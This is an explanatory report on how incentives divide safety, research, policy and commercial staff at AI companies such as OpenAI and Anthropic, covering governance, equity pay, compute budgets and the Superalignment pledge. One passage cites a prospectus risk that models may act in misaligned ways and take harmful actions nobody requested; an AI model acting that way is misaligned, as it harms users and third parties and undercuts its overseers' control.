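# Conflicting incentives of policy, research and commercial teams inside AI companies

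## The groups inside an AI company and the decisions they contest

Companies that train large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, employ researchers to make the models more capable, safety specialists to look for harm the models could do, policy staff to deal with governments, and commercial staff to make sales. Managers reward each group for different results, so the groups often want different things from the same decision. The founders, investors and directors above them have interests of their own. Disagreements arise most often over how to divide the company's computing power, when to release a model, what researchers may publish, and what the company asks of governments.

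### The split at OpenAI, 2020–21

OpenAI introduced GPT-3, then its most powerful language model, in May 2020. Soon afterwards it launched its first commercial product, paid access to its models. In December 2020 seven senior people left the company, led by Dario Amodei, its vice president of research. In 2021 they founded Anthropic, now OpenAI's closest rival.

In its notice of the departure, OpenAI (2020) came close to describing a split between researchers and the commercial side. It said the leavers had told the company that their new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". The notice shows what OpenAI chose to announce, but it is only second-hand evidence of why the seven left. In the same notice, OpenAI put research, product and partnerships under one executive, Mira Murati, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called safety a company-wide priority.

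Amodei has explained several times why he left OpenAI, each time first-hand and some years afterwards. In Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he described a group who trusted one another and believed two things more strongly than most of their colleagues: that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that scale alone would not give them good values. In late 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he denied that they left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or that they disliked commercialisation, in which he had taken part himself. He said the dispute was about how to commercialise, and about whether safety was more than something a company says "because it helps with recruiting". By June 2026 he was emphasising trust. Mint's *Why argue with someone you don't trust?* quotes him asking why anyone would argue with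 a person whose vision they do not share and whom they do not trust. His sister Daniela Amodei, another of the seven and now Anthropic's president, gives a gentler account. McDowell (2026) recorded her saying at Stanford that they were "running towards something versus running away from something".

Journalists who interviewed people around the split describe personal conflicts as well as safety concerns. Mint's *The decadelong feud shaping the future of AI*, a Wall Street Journal report, attributes the split to both safety concerns and jockeying over power and credit. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*, which summarises the same report, highlights friction between Amodei and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Kevin Roose drew on more than 150 interviews for an article in The Atlantic in September 2026. According to 龙's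 *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, a Chinese summary of Roose's article, Amodei had lost confidence in both Altman and Brockman, and he resented the turn to commerce as a breach of OpenAI's founding promise to work free of any need for financial returns. 量子位's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), another summary of the article, reports that the two sides then negotiated how many staff Amodei could take, how long each would refrain from hiring the other's people, and whether they could criticise each other in public.

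Roose's and Amodei's accounts of commercialisation contradict each other. Amodei knows his own motives best, but he issued his denial as the head of a company that sells models. The forecast that OpenAI passed on in 2020 did not hold. Anthropic took in $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by the commentator thezvi of the prospectus for the company's planned stock market listing.

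The seven also came from different departments, so their case does not fit a story of one department against another. Daniela Amodei had been vice president of safety and policy, Jack Clark had been policy director, and Tom Brown had led the engineering behind GPT-3.

### Who wants what

The table gives the usual pattern. Individuals depart from it all the time.

| Group | What it produces | What counts as success | What it usually prefers |
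|---|---|---|---|
| Founders and executives | Strategy, funding, final decisions | Growth, a lead over rivals, progress on the stated mission | Freedom to decide, and money to keep training leading models |
| Capability researchers | More capable models | Test scores, new methods, papers | More computing power for experiments |
| Safety teams | Tests, safeguards, research on controlling models | Dangers found or prevented | More time before release, and a say in it |
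| Policy teams | Studies of AI's effects, rules for use, positions on laws | Sound research, workable rules or influence with governments | Evidence, caution or good relations, depending on the job |
| Commercial teams | Products and sales | Revenue and number of users | Earlier release, and computing power for customers |
| Investors | Money, sometimes chips or data centres | Return on the investment | Growth and a believable date for profit |
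| Directors | Oversight and the choice of chief executive | A company that survives and meets its duties | Warning before large decisions |

Chief executives spend much of their time on funding and computing infrastructure. Palazzolo and Efrati of The Information report that Altman told staff he was giving up direct oversight of OpenAI's safety and security teams to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and data centres. The change meant that those teams no longer reported directly to the person who settles disputes, though it need not mean that he cares less about safety.

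Safety teams have an awkward measure of success, since a harm that never happens leaves little to count. Nor do they always want to slow things down. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told Vox in 2023 that the shortage of experiments on the most advanced models was holding safety research back, which is an argument for building such models. Kaplan's position at Anthropic joins the two interests in one person. He helps oversee the development of its models, and the head of its alignment research, Jan Leike, reports to him, as Observer set out in November 2025. (Alignment is the work of making a model do what people intend.)

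"Policy" covers three jobs that can conflict: studying what AI does to society, writing the rules for customers, and representing the company to governments. One person may do more than one of these jobs. Clark led Anthropic's policy work in 2025, and he now heads its public benefit work and an internal think tank, according to The New Indian Express' *Five things to know about Anthropic*. An economist who resigned from OpenAI complained in a farewell message of a growing tension between rigorous analysis and serving as "an informal promotional entity" for the company (quoted in TechBriefly, 2026).

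Fortune (2026) points out that the longer a company takes to turn a profit, the riskier it is for its investors. But Anthropic's largest investors also sell to it. The commitments thezvi lists for Anthropic include $111 billion for Google's cloud computing and $110 billion for Amazon's, so both companies earn money from Anthropic's spending on computing whether or not their shares in it ever pay off.

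The groups overlap heavily, mainly because employees hold shares. A successful product launch benefits a safety researcher who owns valuable stock as well as the sales staff. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, staff who held equity joined Microsoft and other investors in pressing for his return, according to TIME. People on the business side may also have joined for the mission. Daniela Amodei, who runs Anthropic's operations, has no technical training. She worked in global health and on a political campaign before she entered technology, and she describes each move as a search for more impact.

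Dario Amodei told Fridman that it is very hard to get anything done in a company made up of "fiefdoms", each optimising for its own ends, and that shared purpose and careful hiring prevent this. Anthropic had nearly a thousand employees at the time and now has about 5,300.

### Goals, beliefs and information

Two people in one company can disagree about a decision for quite different reasons, and the remedy depends on which reason it is.

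The groups may have different goals. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, gave TIME an example. A company gains economically from every week that it has the best model on the market, while its safety researchers gain confidence from every extra week of testing. A sales manager and a tester could agree on every fact about the model and still want different launch dates. Daniela Amodei thinks such clashes are rarer than outsiders suppose, because business customers do not want unreliable models either. She said at Stanford that safety and revenue were "100% in alignment" until recently, but that models now improve so fast that the two compete for time. She would have reason to say clashes are rare even if they weren't, but her argument about customers is sound for harms that customers notice. It is much weaker for harms to other people, such as the victims of a cyberattack carried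 out with the model.

Groups may also share a goal but hold different beliefs about risk. Anthropic's safety framework, its published rules on the tests and safeguards that a model needs, sets levels of danger with stricter precautions at each level. When Fridman asked how soon models would reach the next two levels, Amodei replied that the question was "hotly debated within the company". A 2017 dispute over fundraising at OpenAI also involved different beliefs about risk. On Roose's account, as 龙 relays it, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, considered raising funds by auctioning rights to future artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can do) among governments. They reasoned that governments would eventually take such a technology from a private company anyway. Amodei predicted an arms race and wrote to them in December 2017 that the plan would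 intensify it. He also found the idea morally repugnant, so the dispute was not only about risk. OpenAI disputes this description of the plan and says that it briefly considered becoming an international project but never considered selling such a system to any country.

Conflicts of information arise when one side knows something the other does not. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified under oath in 2026 that the board "voiced extreme concern" that it had not been told about ChatGPT's release beforehand, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. Zilis is not a neutral witness. She works for one of Elon Musk's companies and has four children with him, and Musk was suing OpenAI in that trial. Amodei's complaints about Altman included a smaller case. During the private test of GPT-3, Amodei asked for the list of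 approved customers and received one, but he says he later found a longer list that Altman had not mentioned.

Disclosure can settle a conflict between people who have different information, and better tests can at least narrow a conflict of beliefs. When people have different goals, someone must change what the company rewards or who makes the decision. Distrust blocks all of these remedies, because people who suspect a colleague of hiding things will not trust that colleague's test results or promises. Amodei's remark about the futility of arguing fits a dispute in which people had stopped trusting each other.

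### Who takes the four decisions

Every large AI company is short of compute, the computing power used to train, test and run models. The chief executive and the heads of research normally divide it, and every group wants more. According to Palazzolo and Efrati, Altman announced the closure of OpenAI's Sora video app after employees complained that it was a drag on computing resources, and Disney then dropped a planned $1 billion investment.

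The chief executive also decides whether to release a model, normally after hearing from product and safety staff. At companies that have a safety framework, the chief executive must show that the model meets it. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos class of models from most customers because of what the models could do in cyberattacks. Daniela Amodei said telling customers this was "uncomfortable".

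Research managers usually decide whether a paper can be published. Executives and lawyers step in when it might reveal a method to competitors or embarrass the company.

The chief executive and the head of policy set the company's position on public policy, and the rest of the staff may learn it from the news. Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic proposed changes to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and was fairly positive about the bill after some of them were adopted. The governor then vetoed it.

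Directors rarely take any of these decisions themselves. Their power lies in choosing, and if need be removing, the person who does.

### Boards, duties and votes

A board of directors oversees a company on behalf of its owners. It appoints the chief executive, approves major steps such as a merger, and leaves daily management to the executives. Some boards delegate particular subjects to committees. Anthropic's board has a committee for safety and risk. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

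Directors owe fiduciary duties, which require them to act with care and put the interests of the company and its shareholders ahead of their own. In an ordinary company, this broadly means working to increase the value of the shares, and shareholders can sue if they think the directors have breached their duty. OpenAI's original design removed this pressure by giving control to a nonprofit board, whose directors had no duty to raise profits for shareholders.

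Anthropic instead became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Israel told TIME that shareholders would find it harder to sue a board that put safety ahead of profit, but that he knew of no way for the public to sue a board that put profit ahead of safety. He called the arrangement "a flexibility, not a mandate". A board therefore has legal cover to delay a model on safety grounds, but little to fear from the people it might harm by launching.

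So it matters who picks the directors, and this need not be whoever owns most of the company. A share normally carries both a claim on the company's profits and value and a vote, but companies can separate the two. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes how Anthropic does this in its prospectus. Members of the public will buy Class A shares, which have one vote each and together carry 49.9% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A single Class F share carries the other 50.1%. It belongs to a company made up of the seven founders, each of whom has one vote on how to use it, so any four of them can outvote all other shareholders on those matters.

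The Class F share has no economic rights. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* also describes Class N shares for business partners, which carry an economic stake but generally no vote, and Class E shares for employees other than the founders, which carry votes on limited matters but no economic stake. According to thezvi, Amazon and Google receive Class N shares, and employees receive Class E shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. The founders do not vote on most board seats, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, elects and removes a majority of the directors.

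The founders still have a great deal of money at stake. Each holds between 241 and 245 million Class A shares, counting certain stock options, although they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns buyers that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their short-term or long-term financial interests.

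## How pay and measurement pull the groups apart

Commercial teams can point to products shipped and revenue earned, while safety teams have few results they can count. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, a 1991 paper by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, shows that paying people for measurable results can draw their effort away from work that is harder to measure. This helps to explain the friction between commercial and safety teams without assuming that anyone is greedy or careless.

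### The multitask model

An employer hires a worker who divides effort among several tasks. The employer cannot see the effort, only measures of the results, which luck also affects. Pay is a fixed salary plus a rate for each unit of measured result. The worker keeps adding effort to a task until the extra pay no longer outweighs the extra time and fatigue. If there is only one task, a higher rate leads to more work, and the main limit on the rate is that most people dislike pay that depends on luck.

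Paying a high rate for measured work has another drawback when the job includes a second task that the employer cannot measure well. If the two tasks compete for the worker's time, effort moves to the one that pays. In Holmström and Milgrom's example, a school that pays teachers by test scores may get better scores but less of whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity. The employer may therefore do better with a weak reward for the measurable task, or with a fixed salary.

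A small example shows how this works. The numbers are an illustration and do not describe any company. An employee puts effort s into shipping products and effort f into safety, at a personal cost of

½(s² + f²) + 0.5sf

The squared terms make each extra hour harder than the one before. The last term makes work on either task more tiring the more the employee does of the other. Shipping pays b per unit. Nobody pays for safety, but the employee cares about it as much as if it paid 0.6 per unit. So the employee chooses s and f to make this as large as possible:

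bs + 0.6f − ½(s² + f²) − 0.5sf

At the best choice, a little more of either task would cost exactly what it gains, which means that b = s + 0.5f and 0.6 = f + 0.5s. Solving the two equations gives

s = (b − 0.3)/0.75 and f = (0.6 − 0.5b)/0.75

for any b between 0.3 and 1.2. If the company raises b from 0.4 to 1, shipping goes up from 0.13 to 0.93 and safety drops from 0.53 to 0.13. The employee values safety at 0.6 throughout. A colleague who saw only the behaviour might well conclude that this person had stopped caring.

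| Case | Reward for shipping (b) | Shipping (s) | Safety (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak reward | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Strong reward | 1 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Strong reward, employee values safety at 0.9 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Strong reward, a separate person for each task | 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The whole fall in safety comes from the term 0.5sf. Without it, f would stay at 0.6 however much shipping paid. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the two kinds of work compete. Daniela Amodei has remarked that safety and revenue were aligned until faster progress made them compete for time. In this model, that means the term used to be near zero and has grown.

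How much a company should reward shipping depends on how much safety is worth to it. Suppose a unit of shipping is worth 1 to the company and a unit of safety is worth V. If we ignore luck, the reward rate that gives the company and employee the largest joint gain is 1 − V/2, for V up to 1.4. The best rate is 1 only if the company gains nothing from safety work, and it falls to 0.4 when V = 1.2.

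The company could also pay for safety. In the example, paying 0.3 per unit would bring f back to 0.53 even with the strong reward for shipping. But the company would have to pay for something it can count, such as tests run or reports filed, and staff would then have a reason to run easy tests and write short reports.

Holmström and Milgrom also suggested putting the tasks that are easy to measure into one job and the others into another. AI companies do roughly this when they set up separate safety teams. The split is attractive because, as the last row of the table shows, each specialist works harder at their own task than one person doing both. But it also means that two employees who are rewarded differently have to settle disagreements over shipping and safety, usually just before a launch, rather than one employee weighing the two in private.

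### What people who ship AI products report

In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) asked product managers what helps them use generative AI responsibly and what stops them. A product manager decides what a product team works on first and prepares the product for release. The researchers interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, four-fifths of them from the technology industry, and surveyed 303 people in product jobs, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada.

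One interviewee, given the pseudonym Jae, said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". A manager whose launch fails a check loses a promotion and, Jae complained, may get no guidance on how to fix the problem. Such a manager has reason to resent a safety review even while agreeing with its purpose.

The survey supports the model less strongly. When asked about obstacles, 37% of respondents named a lack of incentives, but 77% named a lack of clarity about what responsible use means. For many of them, the problem comes before pay, because nobody has told them what to aim for. Nearly half had taken steps to protect private data, which a manager can do alone. Only a quarter had audited an AI tool, and 14% had done red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

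Smith and colleagues then tested which workplace conditions were associated with which practices, controlling for firm size and industry. Clear incentives were associated with more auditing, bias testing and red teaming, but had no significant link with protecting data or documenting how a system works. This is about what one would expect of people who do some safety work because they value it and stop when it becomes burdensome.

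In the study's largest figure, respondents whose employer had a policy on generative AI had 14 times the odds of doing red teaming. The researchers describe this as fourteen times the likelihood, which overstates the effect. Multiplying the odds by 14 would raise a 5% chance to about 42%, which is still a large difference. The survey also cannot show that the policy caused the testing, because the same people reported both at the same time and a cautious company may simply have more of each.

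Another interviewee, "Peter", worked among so many teams that he trusted colleagues to have approved a tool already. His remark suggests a drawback of separate safety teams that the simple example leaves out, which is that everyone else can assume the specialists have dealt with safety.

The wider research is consistent with this. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. It finds that staff know more about the risks than they used to and that companies have made responsible AI work more professional and routine, but that training is still limited and organisational support is uneven. Most of the studies rely on interviews and only two used controlled experiments, so the review is much better evidence of what staff complain about than of what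 would happen if a company changed its rewards.

Neither work is mainly about frontier AI companies, the few that train the most advanced models. The product managers' study was open to anyone who used generative AI at work or built it into products. About half the survey respondents called themselves product managers, and a fifth worked in information technology. Google paid for the research. The review covers fairness, privacy and accessibility as well as safety, in all kinds of companies.

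The link between launches and careers probably holds at frontier companies, because they ship software too and hire from the same firms. The percentages do not apply to them, however. A frontier company has safety specialists and a published safety framework, so its staff should be less confused about what to test. They also have much more money that depends on the company's success.

### Shares as pay

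AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares. The usual forms are options, which give an employee the right to buy shares later at a price fixed at the start, and restricted stock units, which are promises of shares in future. Both normally vest, so employees earn them in instalments by staying, often over four years. People who leave generally lose whatever has not vested, and some companies have set conditions on vested equity too.

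Holders of Anthropic's options had paper gains of $119 billion on 30 September 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. About $73 billion of that had vested, and the remaining $46 billion depended on holders staying at the company.

Gains this large come from the rapid rise in the share price. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026) estimates that investors paid the equivalent of $5.61 a share in March 2025 and $58.90 in May 2026. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Someone with options from 2023 or earlier could typically buy shares at about 52 cents each.

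A person's wealth therefore depends mainly on when they joined. Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, told CNN that a junior employee who joined in 2023 or 2024 would probably do much better than a senior one hired early in 2026, according to Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari*.

The number of people who became rich is less certain. Hill estimates that about 5,100 employees, 96% of the workforce, hold more than $1 million in shares, and about 2,800 hold more than $10 million, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. Sacra, a research firm, also estimates 2,800 people, but it counts current and former staff with at least $1 million already vested. Both estimates come from models, and Reuters could not check either one. Anthropic has not published how its shares are spread among staff.

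A share price is a poor measure of any one person's work, because few of Anthropic's employees can move it alone and it also moves for reasons that have nothing to do with them. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* (2026) reports that the shares fell by as much as 10% before the market opened on the day after the listing, amid worries about insider selling and a general slide in AI stocks. Holmström and Milgrom's reasoning suggests that such a noisy reward will do little to steer daily effort.

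Owning shares can affect what staff want from a big decision. Suppose that delaying a model would take 1% off the share price. An employee with $10 million in shares would lose $100,000. Shares therefore give the safety team the same commercial interest as the commercial team. A safety researcher who wants the delay may be torn, because it would also lose them money. Shares can also cause strain between colleagues, since two testers doing the same job can have very different amounts at stake.

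While a company is private, staff usually need its help to turn shares into money. It may arrange a tender offer (a sale in which employees can sell to investors) or buy the shares back itself. In a 2025 buyback, Anthropic let people who had worked there for at least two years sell up to 20% of their shares, capped at $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Another sale followed in April 2026 at $25.91 a share, and Dario and Daniela Amodei were among the sellers. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026) cites a report by The Information that these sales totaled billions of dollars but were smaller than OpenAI's.

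Because the company decides when staff can sell shares and who may take part, anyone waiting to sell has reason to avoid conflict. OpenAI's staff had a share sale pending when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023.

A stock market listing loosens that dependence, though slowly. Insiders normally accept a lock-up, a promise not to sell for some months. Anthropic allowed employees other than the founders to sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, and they may sell another 35% after the company publishes its annual results early in 2027. After that, most of them must use preset trading plans, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Employees with such a plan set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. American rules require them to wait at least 30 days before the first sale, and Anthropic is asking many staff to wait 60.

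An employee with $10 million in shares could therefore take out at most $1 million at once and, if the price didn't change, another $3.5 million early in 2027. The value of the remaining shares, more than half the original holding, would still depend on how the company performs. The rules also give staff a personal interest in how the company looks around the date of its annual results, which makes it awkward for a tester to ask for a delay then.

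Teresa Greenip, an adviser to Anthropic employees, told Business Insider that preset plans could make it easier for executives to discuss sensitive matters with staff, because nobody can rush to sell on what they hear. The plans could also reduce the conflicts that arise when one group knows something another does not. But an employee who learns of a serious danger in a model must stay invested for weeks.

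The founders must hold most of their shares for up to a year, although they may transfer up to 29% after about six months (Financial Express, *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*). Each also planned to sell 3,378,378 shares in the offering itself (Mint, *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, 2026). Existing holders sold 23.65 million shares in the end, seven times that number. At $83 a share, each founder's part comes to about $280 million, or 1.4% of what each held.

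### Pledges to give the money away

In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei first announced the pledge by Anthropic's founders to give away 80% of their shares. He also warned of the dangers of AI and argued that people who get rich from it have a duty to deal with its economic effects. World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*, drawing on Fortune, adds that the company's prospectus describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and that the founders have not decided when or to whom they will give.

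At the listing price, the pledges are worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

Even if the founders keep their word, any who believe the pledged money will save lives have an unselfish reason to want a higher share price. At $83 a share, each would still have about $4 billion and probably little use for another billion, but the value of the pledged 80% also rises and falls with the price. The philosopher Peter Singer called the new AI fortunes "a once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. A delay that costs the company billions also costs the charities billions, and this may be an easier argument to make to a conscientious colleague than one about personal wealth.

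Anthropic's own giving also depends on its share price. It has set aside about 5% of its shares for a public benefit fund, and each time the share price rises by half, its board may add up to another 2%. The company says about a fifth of its shares will go to public purposes, including the founders' pledges and the staff donations it matches, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*.

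Employees hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half their vested shares, and Anthropic adds three shares for every one. Those hired later can pledge up to a quarter, and the company adds one share for every one. Anthropic's matching gifts for August 2026 came to $2 billion, so employees must have given between about $700 million and $2 billion in shares that month, depending on how many qualified for the higher rate.

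### Mission, customers and the fear of losing everything

Donations on that scale support one objection to the whole argument, that AI companies hire people who care about the mission. In the worked example, such hiring could offset the effect of the strong reward. An employee who values safety at 0.9 instead of 0.6 puts as much effort into it under the strong reward as the original employee did under the weak one.

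However, the company would have to screen applicants for motive more carefully as rewards grow, and the rewards at Anthropic have grown very quickly. More than four-fifths of current staff have joined since the end of 2024, while Anthropic was using shares as a main recruiting tool and their value was multiplying. Some would have joined without the shares, but the company can no longer easily tell which.

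The fact that few people leave does not prove much either. Benson says that Anthropic has lost very few staff, and he attributes this partly to people knowing how much money they would lose by leaving. The August donations are better evidence because the donors gave up something valuable, but an employee can be generous with money and still want the next model released on time.

Customers might instead give the company a commercial reason to invest in safety. Anthropic charges mainly by use, so a dissatisfied customer can cut its spending quickly, and the company's five largest customers bring in about a quarter of its revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Customers that large could insist on reliable models. If they did, safety work that made models more reliable would show up in the sales figures, which would partly solve the measurement problem.

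Recent experience suggests that customers mostly reward how well a model performs. thezvi attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to a period when its models did worse in practical use while OpenAI's improved. He also mentions problems over how long Anthropic keeps customers' data, a trust issue that directly affects buyers. A sales team that earns its bonus on revenue gets the same credit for sales to customers who break the company's terms of service as for any other sales. Anthropic estimates that such customers, probably including rivals who trained their own models on its answers, brought in 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue. Applied to the nine-month revenue of $33.24 billion that The Tech Portal gives, that is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

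The remaining objection is that shareholders should want safe models more than anybody, because a disaster would wipe out the value of their shares. This is partly right. The first of the 88 risks that Anthropic lists for investors is that its models may behave in unintended or misaligned ways and take harmful actions that nobody asked for. An employee with $10 million in shares has a real reason to prevent a scandal that would ruin the company.

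But shareholders can lose only the value of their shares, while the harm to other people can be much larger. In another invented case, a release would raise the value of a $1.5 trillion company by 5%, but with a 1% chance of a catastrophe that destroys the company and does $10 trillion of damage to others. On average, shareholders gain about $59 billion and everyone else loses $100 billion. An employee who thought only of the shares would vote to release. In the most extreme case, the share price is no guide at all because, as thezvi observes, Anthropic's shares and bonds perform identically if AI kills everyone.

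He also thinks that Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. This is one critic's reading, and lawyers write prospectuses cautiously. Still, playing these down is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors reward caution, because a company that believed this would have good reason to advertise how much it was prepared to spend on safety.

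Timing weakens the objection further, because harm from a model may take years to appear, while an employee can sell up to 45% of their shares by early 2027 and the rest in stages after that. Founders face the longest lock-ups, but even those end about a year after the listing.

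## Dividing computing power and staff between research, safety and products

Research, safety and product teams compete for chips and staff, even when their employees all gain from a higher share price. Training a large model occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Researchers also need chips for smaller experiments, safety teams need them for tests, and chatbots use them for every answer they give a customer.

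### How teams ask for compute

A company cannot quickly add chips when its teams all need more at once. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and usually pays more per unit for capacity it rents at short notice. Until new capacity arrives, extra chips for one team mostly have to come from another.

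*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, Fortune, 2024) reports that OpenAI managers reviewed each team's compute budget every quarter. A team with a new project could ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times in February 2026, says researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits", much as they do at other large technology companies. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose the split.

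Executives have to rank these requests by what they expect in return. A product manager can say how many customers are waiting. The next flagship model has no sales yet, but the researchers training it can point to what the last one earned. A safety researcher may want the same chips to test whether a method of supervising models would still work on one far more capable than any that exists. The answer may not matter for years, and competitors would benefit from it as much as the company that funded the research. OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to share such results widely and to help make other companies' models safe. Sharing makes the research more valuable to the public but gives OpenAI no advantage in sales.

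Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of the revenue a company keeps by refusing a request for compute. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers, or about $6.80 of revenue for each dollar of that spending. It also said that customers wanted more compute than it had. If those customers would have paid the average rate, a safety project using $10 million of compute would have cost Anthropic about $68 million in sales. The real loss would probably be smaller, because a company short of chips has reason to serve its highest-paying customers first. A training run of the same size would give up the same sales, but the people proposing it can offer a better product in return.

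Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, described this competition in an email two days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. The email became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit, and the website Internal Tech Emails has reproduced it. Scott saw a "perfectly natural tension" between OpenAI's research and applied divisions. Because the applied side was succeeding, he wrote, staff and GPUs (the chips that run most AI models) had gone to ChatGPT and to OpenAI's paid service for developers. He listed this among the issues that had set Sutskever, then chief scientist and a board member, against Altman. Scott was giving Microsoft's "best understanding" from outside OpenAI, so his account of Sutskever's motives is second-hand.

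Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has made a similar complaint in public. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* describes a video in which he said demand for products such as image generation was making it hard to launch features and invest in research. He was also defending OpenAI's huge spending on data centres, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. In June 2026 he predicted that there would never be enough compute in the world to meet demand, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*. If he is right, buying more chips will not end the competition between teams.

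### What the accounts show

Anthropic's prospectus contains the best public figures on how a leading AI company splits its compute between customers and research. The amounts in this table are in billions of dollars, and some are estimates by Tom's Hardware.

| Use of compute at Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers, at most | 1.02 (44%) | 2.38 (27%) |
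| Free access to its models, at most (estimate) | 0.12 (5%) | 0.64 (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | 1.20 (51%) | 5.93 (66%) |
| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |

The share of Anthropic's compute used to serve customers fell while its revenue rose fourteenfold, which suggests that products do not always crowd out research. Serving customers had become cheaper per dollar of sales. The chip shortage also held serving costs down because Anthropic could not meet all the demand.

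Research that improves the next model has a strong commercial case. thezvi reads the prospectus as a plan built on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better models, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Capability researchers can therefore argue that the company needs to give them chips in order to survive, an argument that most safety researchers would find harder to make.

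OpenAI's accounts show a similar split. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published details from audited documents that the Financial Times verified. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that research and development cost $19.18 billion in 2025, while the cost of revenue, which includes running models for customers, was $7.5 billion. Research took 72% of the two combined, down from 75% the year before. These costs include much besides chips, so they don't show how OpenAI divided its computing power. Of the research spending, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier of computing power for most of its history.

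Anthropic's computing contracts may strengthen its commercial side. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, more than twice its annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses the chips. The new capacity should ease the shortage, but managers will need much more of it to earn money.

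None of these figures includes a separate amount for safety. Training a flagship model, trying out a new design and testing for dangerous behaviour can all count as research. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta do not publish the share of their compute that goes to safety.

Zico Kolter, the director who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified in the Musk trial that about 200 people there work on safety, according to TechYes, which reposted The Verge's coverage. He included the alignment team and teams that build guardrails, evaluate models, write rules for their behaviour and investigate misuse. Many of these people prepare current products for release. The figure gives little indication of how many study the control of future models, or how much compute they get. In a 2026 review, Deng and colleagues found uneven organisational support for responsible AI staff across the industry.

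### The Superalignment pledge

OpenAI once promised a specific amount of computing power for safety research. On 5 July 2023 it announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Sutskever and Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, were to lead it. They planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human researcher, and then scale up its work, which would require "vast amounts of compute".

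OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) states the company's computing pledge in two ways. In the opening lines, OpenAI announces a new team and promises "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date to this effort". Later it adds a time frame, promising "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" for the problem of aligning superintelligent systems. It calls the team its "chief basic research bet" on the problem but expects many other teams to contribute.

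Leike said at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). He left out the words "secured to date". The South China Morning Post referred to compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could easily take to include chips still to come.

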